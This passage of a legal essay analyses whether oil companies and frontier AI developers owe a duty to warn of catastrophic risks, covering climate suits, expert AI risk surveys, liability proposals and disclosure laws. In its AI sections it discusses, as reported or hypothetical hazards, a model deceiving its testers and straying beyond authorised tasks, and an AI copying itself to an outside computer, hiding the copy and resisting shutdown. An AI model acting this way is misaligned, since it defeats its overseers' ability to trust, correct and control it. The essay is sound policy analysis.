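Juliana Leon, 65, died of overheating in Seattle on June 28, 2021, during a heat wave in the Pacific Northwest. In 2025 her daughter sued ExxonMobil and other oil companies for wrongful death in a Washington state court. The suit, *Leon v. Exxon Mobil*, is based partly on the companies' alleged failure to warn. It survived their motions to dismiss in July 2026. A judge generally assumes at that stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that the companies caused her death.

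A suit over a single death avoids some of the difficulties that the cities face. The Maryland court rejected the private nuisance claims partly because the governments had suffered the same kind of harm as everyone else, whereas Leon's death was a harm specific to her. It happened on a known date and in a known place, and courts have long compensated families for such losses. Leon's daughter is also not asking a court to make the oil industry pay for a city's sea walls, so her suit looks less like an attempt to set climate policy.

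Identifying a victim afterwards does not narrow the duty. The duty depends on what the companies should have done beforehand, and in 1990 nobody could have known that Juliana Leon would be one of the victims. Gould wrote that no single sale of fuel creates a foreseeable risk to any identifiable person, and that remains true.

Causation may be even harder to prove. If honest warnings would have made a city's floods slightly smaller, the city can claim the difference, but a death cannot be divided this way. If the warnings had made that day in Seattle a hundredth of a degree cooler, Leon would almost certainly still have died, so her family would recover nothing under the but-for test. Scientists can estimate how much climate change as a whole contributed to a heat wave, but her family needs to know how much the companies' silence contributed. The family would have a stronger case if it could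 show that she would have protected herself after a warning about extreme heat, though the companies could reply that weather forecasters were already giving such warnings.

### A farmer below a glacial lake

The claimants in these American cases have already suffered damage, but Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the German energy company RWE over the risk of a future flood. His house in Huaraz stands below a lake fed by melting glaciers, and he feared that ice or rock would fall into the lake and flood the valley. He asked RWE to pay about 0.47% of the cost of protecting the town, or about €17,000, which matched his original estimate of the company's share of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions.

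The Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed Lliuya's claim against RWE in May 2025, but it accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable to a property owner on the other side of the world. It held that RWE's small share of emissions, the long causal chain and the permits for its power stations did not rule out liability. The claim failed because the judges found that the danger to Lliuya's own house was too small. The court's expert evidence put the chance of a flood reaching the house in the next thirty years at about 1%, and any such flood would have been only a few centimetres deep and would not have threatened the building.

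A 1% chance over thirty years is about 1 in 3,000 a year. An event with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 has about a 0.3% chance over the same period, so it would fail a test based only on probability. But the Hamm court did not have to decide whether 1% would be enough if the flood were likely to kill everyone in the house, so its ruling is not a reliable guide to unlikely but catastrophic dangers.

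Lliuya sued RWE under the German law that protects property from interference, so he did not have to prove that the company had been careless. He already knew about the lake and did not complain that RWE had failed to warn him. His claim for 0.47% of a shared expense depended on what RWE had emitted, not on how people would have responded to information. German judges could therefore accept it more easily than an American jury could accept that a warning from one company would have prevented a flood.

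In *Smith v Fonterra* (2024), the Supreme Court of New Zealand also refused to rule out liability in advance. Mike Smith, a Māori climate campaigner, had sued seven large companies that emit greenhouse gases or supply fossil fuels. A lower court had dismissed his claims, which included public nuisance, negligence and a proposed new tort of damage to the climate system. The Supreme Court restored all of them so that they could go to trial, without deciding whether any of the companies was liable. The case may help to decide whether firms can owe a duty over a shared hazard. It is less useful on what they must say about the hazard, because Smith wants the companies to cut their emissions.

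### When the damage has not happened yet

Honolulu can show a court flooded roads and eroded beaches and explain how burning oil helped to damage them. Someone who fears an unrealised risk has no damage to show, and if the risk is disputed, she may be unable to explain how it would cause any. The city also wants money to plan and prepare for future effects. The lawyers and journalists in *Clapper* similarly spent money to avoid surveillance, but this did not give them standing because the harm they feared was too speculative. Honolulu's preparations are easier to justify because the sea has already risen.

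The allegation of deception may not apply to a disputed risk either. Honolulu claims that the companies invented scientific doubts that their own researchers did not share. If experts genuinely disagree about a risk, a company that says so is telling the truth. A claimant would then have to rely on the company's failure to warn alone, unless she could show that its private assessment of the risk was very different from its public one.

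The distinction between the people who receive a warning and the people it protects still applies. When nobody can avoid a danger, a warning helps only if it persuades customers, investors or legislators to reduce it. The claimant has to prove that they would have acted on the warning, and the wider the danger, the more people would have had to act.

Gould's objection to guesswork has less force before the harm occurs, at least if the claimant wants a warning rather than money. A judge would not need to reconstruct thirty years of history or calculate the harm caused by the failure to warn, although a federal judge would still need some reason to think that a warning would reduce the risk. Booth's objection would be just as strong as in the climate cases. She found no duty to warn because the companies would have owed it to so many people, and they would owe it to just as many before anyone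 was hurt.

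## Applying the rule to frontier AI developers

The judges who dismissed the suit over the Large Hadron Collider never mentioned a probability. A claimant suing a frontier AI developer could give the court several estimates of the probability of catastrophe, along with the developers' own statements that the danger is real. But the estimates differ so widely that each side could cite some to support its case.

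### What the experts estimate

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts in 37 countries on 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey ran from September to November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions in several rounds and read one another's anonymous reasons in between. For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad the consequences might be by late 2030.

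A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial loss, or damage on a similar scale to something like democracy or privacy. If companies and governments took no new precautions, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing one. Their answers for five of the risks were:

| Risk | No new precautions | Cost-effective precautions |
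|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 17% | 7% |
| AI systems that pursue unintended goals | 17% | 9% |

Even with precautions, no risk fell below 5%. The figures should not be added together, because the risks overlap.

A court could not put these numbers directly into Hand's formula. The created-hazard rule covers physical harm, but a $100 billion fraud that injured nobody would count as a catastrophe in this study. Each expert gave one set of odds for all kinds of harm combined, so nobody can tell how much of the 21.5% represents deaths.

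The choice of experts also matters. Some nominated themselves on a public form, and colleagues recommended others. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 took part. Each expert rated only risks in their own field. As few as 34 people therefore judged some risks, and people who study a danger for a living may think it larger than others do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the figures as a summary of what the experts believe.

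Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for a disaster that kills 800 million people, not one million. They also cite roughly 3% for human extinction from AI this century. Specialists often give higher odds of extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasts do.

Sceptics can add that no AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can check whether an expert who says 20% is a better judge than one who says 0.2%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even powerful AI will spread slowly through the economy, and that people can control it by ordinary means such as audits and monitoring. The sceptics are right that the percentages are rough, but the lack of a catastrophe so far is little evidence about the safety of much more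 capable systems, and it would not justify an estimate of zero.

The heads of several developers have sided with the worried experts. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

### Three hazards, three results

The result depends on which hazard the claimant chooses. The table applies each part of the rule to an ability a developer has measured, a fault it has found in testing, and a disaster it fears.

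| | Hacking ability of a finished model | Deception found in testing | Extinction through loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Yes, if an attack could injure people | Probably, once somebody relies on the model | Doubtful until somebody builds a system capable of it |
| Probability | High enough if attackers can get the model | Unknown | Disputed, but enough given the size of the loss |
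| Evidence | Strong | Strong on the behaviour, weak on the harm | Mostly expert opinion |
| Injury | Only after an attack | Only after an accident | None beforehand, and perhaps no court afterwards |
| Contribution | Clear if the attack can be traced | One developer | Many developers |

### A model that can break into computers

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, giving it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, affecting every major operating system and web browser. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but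 was less sure that the model was better at finding them in practice.

This is the claimant's best case on danger and evidence. The model exists, its maker tested it, and anyone can see how an attack on a hospital's computers might kill a patient. An attack that only stole money from a bank account would not be enough to trigger the duty. Anthropic did not write the faulty software, just as the Hampshire firefighters did not start the fire, but a developer makes an existing danger worse if it gives attackers a better tool for exploiting the software's flaws.

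The attacker's role complicates the duty. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024), in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer for the research organisation RAND, report that most American courts hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling somebody else's foreseeable wrongdoing. Some courts require the wrongdoing to be especially foreseeable, and some refuse to find a duty at all. Developers' precautions against misuse can count against them here, because they suggest that the developers saw it coming. (OpenAI denies that it had a duty to warn in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, but that case concerns harm already done by an identified user.)

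A warning would also be very useful, because a software company that learns of a flaw can repair it. Anthropic did much of what a duty to warn would require when it gave the model to defenders first. A developer that released the same model to everyone without notice would be in a much worse legal position.

Nobody could claim damages until an attack had injured someone, and the victim would then have to show that the attacker had used the developer's model. Ramakrishnan points out that this is easier to prove if the developer runs the model on its own computers and keeps records than if anyone can download it. The need to prove causation therefore gives developers a reason to make their models downloadable, which is the riskier kind of release.

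She would also have to show that a warning would have saved her. Courts often make this easier by applying the heeding presumption, which lets a jury assume that people would have followed an adequate warning. That assumption is reasonable for a hospital that would probably have installed an urgent repair.

### A model that deceived its testers

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

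Deception by itself injures nobody. But suppose an engineer at a chemical plant asks such a model whether it has checked a pressure valve, and the model falsely answers that it has. The type of accident is easy to describe, so the claimant can probably show a danger once somebody relies on the model for such work.

The probability of harm is much harder to establish. Like the rat study of the suspected toxin, the tests show a bad property but don't measure how often it would hurt anybody in ordinary use. A claimant would start from a stronger position than Rosa's family did against the taser company, because the developer itself had observed the behaviour, but she would still need evidence linking that behaviour to injuries.

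OpenAI withheld the model, which is a better precaution than a warning, and under *Domagala* a jury could accept that as reasonable care. That defence is complete only if the developer also stops using the model internally. Ramakrishnan notes that a model in internal use might escape and do damage outside. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, warn that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods without regulators' knowledge. The people at risk would then learn about the fault only if the developer told them.

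Contribution is the easiest point for the claimant to prove. One developer made the model and ran the tests, so its rivals' general warnings about AI could not have included the results of those tests.

### A system that nobody can control

The third hazard is that an AI system might pursue goals nobody gave it, prevent people from switching it off and eventually kill everyone. The usual fear concerns systems more capable than any now in use, so they seem comparable to the press that existed only as drawings. But several firms are trying to build such systems, and ordinary negligence would apply by the time a firm was about to switch one on.

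A low probability does not defeat the claim. The lowest of the tournament estimates is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that kills 800 million people. At $10 million a life, the expected loss is $800 billion, so a warning that reduced that loss by even a millionth would be worth $800,000.

The warning might not avert even that much, because nobody can escape the catastrophe by moving away. A reader could vote, protest or cancel a subscription, but the claimant would have to show that enough people would have done so to change what governments or developers did. Justice Gould thought a jury in the climate cases could only guess at such things. The heeding presumption would not help the claimant, because it assumes that people follow a warning's advice, and this warning contains hardly any.

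A plaintiff would also have no injury to sue over until it was too late for a warning to help. On contribution, a developer could say that its competitors had already announced the danger, but it could not excuse its silence by saying a rival would have built the system anyway. Justice Booth's objection to a duty to warn the whole human race would also apply literally.

She would do better with a narrower claim. Suppose a developer's tests showed that one of its models had copied itself to an outside computer and hidden the copy. She could then identify a system, a test result, a company that knew about it, and people able to act on a warning, such as the owners of the outside computer. Her claim would be much more like the one about a deceptive model, and she would not have to prove that the model could kill everyone.

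### Damages for a disaster that has not happened

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, accepts that the worst AI disasters would leave nobody able to pay or collect compensation. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes charging developers for those disasters in advance, through punitive damages in cases about smaller accidents.

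Suppose an AI agent causes $10 million of damage at a port, and the carelessness behind the accident also created a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. If each life is valued at $10 million, the expected loss from the larger disaster is another $10 million. The developer would owe $20 million in total, but Weil would add the second $10 million only to the extent that the cheapest way to prevent the port accident would also have reduced the larger risk.

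In his summary, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he concedes that no precedent bases punitive damages on unrealised risks, and that courts award them only for malicious or reckless conduct. He therefore thinks legislation is more likely than court rulings to allow such damages. He would also apply strict liability and require developers to carry more insurance as their models become more capable.

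Nobody can sue over the risk of extinction alone, but under the proposal a developer could have to pay for that risk when someone sues over a smaller injury. This works only if developers expect smaller accidents to happen first, as Weil agrees, and someone would have to quantify the disputed risk. The proposal also would not require developers to tell the public anything.

Ramakrishnan prefers to keep negligence as the main rule. Weil thinks negligence cannot reach a developer that takes every known precaution but still releases a dangerous model, because courts examine the precautions and not the decision to release. Ramakrishnan replies that courts sometimes condemn the activity itself. He quotes Lord Reid in *Bolton*, who said that people should not play cricket where they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court similarly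 described a drug company's duty as ranging from a warning, to a stronger warning, to taking the drug off the market.

That range matters a great deal for extinction. Even if a warning would protect almost nobody, a developer still has a duty of care, and reasonable care may require it not to build or release the system.

Ramakrishnan also makes an argument based on bankruptcy. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, or in a more profitable way that has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, it would lose everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, it might keep its assets by persuading a jury that it had been careful. This is a good reason to doubt strict liability for the largest disasters, but a weaker one for accidents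 whose damage a developer could pay for.

### Insurance and the nuclear comparison

Legislators faced a similar problem with nuclear power, where one accident could cost more than any company owned. Kierans and colleagues describe the US solution, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps liability at the most insurance the industry can get. The Act should get victims paid quickly, but the cap does not reduce the harm.

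In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes adapting this system for AI. The developer alone would be liable, whether or not it had been careless, up to a limit well above what it could pay itself. It would also have to buy insurance. The rule would cover events that caused catastrophic losses or "easily could have caused" them, so it would include some near misses.

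Insurers would then have a reason to inspect laboratories and press for safer practices. Trout gives an example of an effective private warning. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects American plants, once told a company's board and the federal regulator that managers had ignored its warnings. The company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Residents near a reactor could not have judged its safety or forced out its managers, so warning the board and the regulator, who could, was more useful than warning the residents.

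The comparison is limited because engineers know how a reactor melts down, while how people might lose control of AI is still disputed. Insurers would therefore have to set prices with little evidence. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, argues that insurers have priced other rare disasters. But he expects the benefits of insurance only if governments require it for catastrophic risks and encourage a specialised insurer, ideally one the developers own jointly.

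### Is tort law the wrong tool?

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives tort law a supporting role until governments regulate developers properly. Weil disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), arguing that liability directly addresses the basic problem that developers put other people at risk without paying for it.

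Others would reduce tort law's role further. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a high standard of care. Participation would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain protection from tort claims over what customers did with their models. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier goes further. According to *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025), he supported a federal moratorium on state AI rules, partly because he thinks the norms of AI are too new for courts to rely on existing tort law.

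Frazier has a point about norms, since jurors know much less about training AI models than about driving on ice. But courts don't have to wait for an industry to settle its own practices. In 1932 Learned Hand held the owner of two tugs responsible for sending them out without working radios, although most tugs had none. Kierans and colleagues use the case to argue that voluntary AI safety standards already have legal force, because a court can treat them as evidence of reasonable care even if few developers follow them.

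The law will probably remain unsettled for some time. The RAND primer predicts that different states will reach different answers, especially about misuse by third parties. The American Law Institute has begun a project on AI liability, with Ramakrishnan as one of its two reporters, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*.

### Laws that require disclosure

California, New York and the European Union have avoided most of these difficulties by writing disclosure duties into legislation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports that Illinois has also enacted a law of this kind. The three best-known schemes work as follows:

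| Scheme | Who must comply | What they disclose, and to whom | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | To the public, a safety framework and a report on each new model; to the state's emergency office, serious incidents and summaries of the risks from internal use | In force since January 2026 |
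| New York's RAISE Act | As amended, much the same companies | To the public, a safety framework; to the state, serious incidents within 72 hours | Enacted, and due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, presumed to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | To the EU's AI Office, a safety framework, a report on each model and serious incidents | Duties in force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

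Following the voluntary EU code is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the Act's binding duties.

These laws cover developers based on their size and the computing power they use, so they apply without proof that a model is dangerous, agreement on the odds of a disaster, or an injury. Each company reports on its own models regardless of what its competitors do. Public authorities enforce the rules, so enforcement does not depend on a private citizen having standing to sue.

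The laws can also cover harms that are hard to litigate. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Ramakrishnan notes that the California and New York definitions include a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. California's also includes a model that evades its developer's control.

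But the stranger gets fewer rights. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but a member of the public cannot claim damages under the statute. Incident reports go to officials, and the people in danger may never see them. California also defines an incident narrowly, counting a model's deception of its developer only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The behaviour reported for GPT-6.1 Astra might therefore not have qualified, depending on how OpenAI found it.

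Congress could still displace the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a June House proposal from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the proposal would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, but would stop states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models." *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. The draft would create a federal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models.

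Neither draft had become law by late October, when Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reported that there was no comprehensive federal AI statute and that the White House wanted to stop the states' laws. The wording of any federal statute would also matter for negligence claims, as it did in *Durnell*. A ban on laws that target AI development might not affect negligence claims, because negligence law applies to everyone, but a broader clause could block both failure-to-warn suits and the state statutes.

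### What a warning would have to say

Developers might argue that they have already warned everyone, since newspapers around the world reported the 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI. This is a fairly good defence for the general risk, because another letter saying that AI might kill everybody would add little to what the public had already heard.

A public statement about extinction is a poor defence once a developer knows of a specific danger, because it does not tell a hospital that a particular model can break into its network. It is inadequate as a warning, like the flares in *Montgomery*, which were put in the wrong place.

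An adequate warning would name the system and explain what the developer had found, how the developer had tested for it and how confident the developer was in the finding. It would also describe the kind of accident that might follow and what the reader could do about it. If experts disagreed, the developer could say so in the warning, because *Finn* allows a cautious notice when the evidence is weak.

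Different readers would need different notices. Suppose a developer discovers that its model can take over a common type of hospital ventilator. It should tell the manufacturer exactly where the flaw is, and tell hospitals to install the fix by a certain date. Publishing the details would help attackers, so the developer should tell the public only that the model has this kind of ability and that its release is delayed. For a model that deceives its users, the developer could state how often the model gave false reports in tests and advise customers not to let it control machinery without a person checking its work.

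A developer can avoid a duty to disclose specific findings by never looking for risks. Ramakrishnan worries that tort law already discourages developers from investigating, because test results can become evidence against them. He argues that this is especially serious for AI because the developers have most of the expertise needed to find the dangers. He suggests that legislatures impose extra damages on a developer that injures someone after failing to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm.

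*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) offers some support for this emphasis. In early 2025, 24 American experts assessed 11 kinds of measure for the study. They were not optimistic about most of them, but they rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the two most promising. Mandatory audits and mandatory standards were among the least promising. The panel was small and answered before any of the American disclosure laws had passed.

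The most useful warning about extinction would contain evidence that outsiders could check. A developer could say which tests for loss of control it runs, what the latest results were and which result would make it stop. Ordinary readers could do little with this information, but legislators and regulators could compare it with what other developers report and decide whether to intervene. The disclosure laws already require some of this information, though they mostly let each developer decide which result would be bad enough to make it stop.
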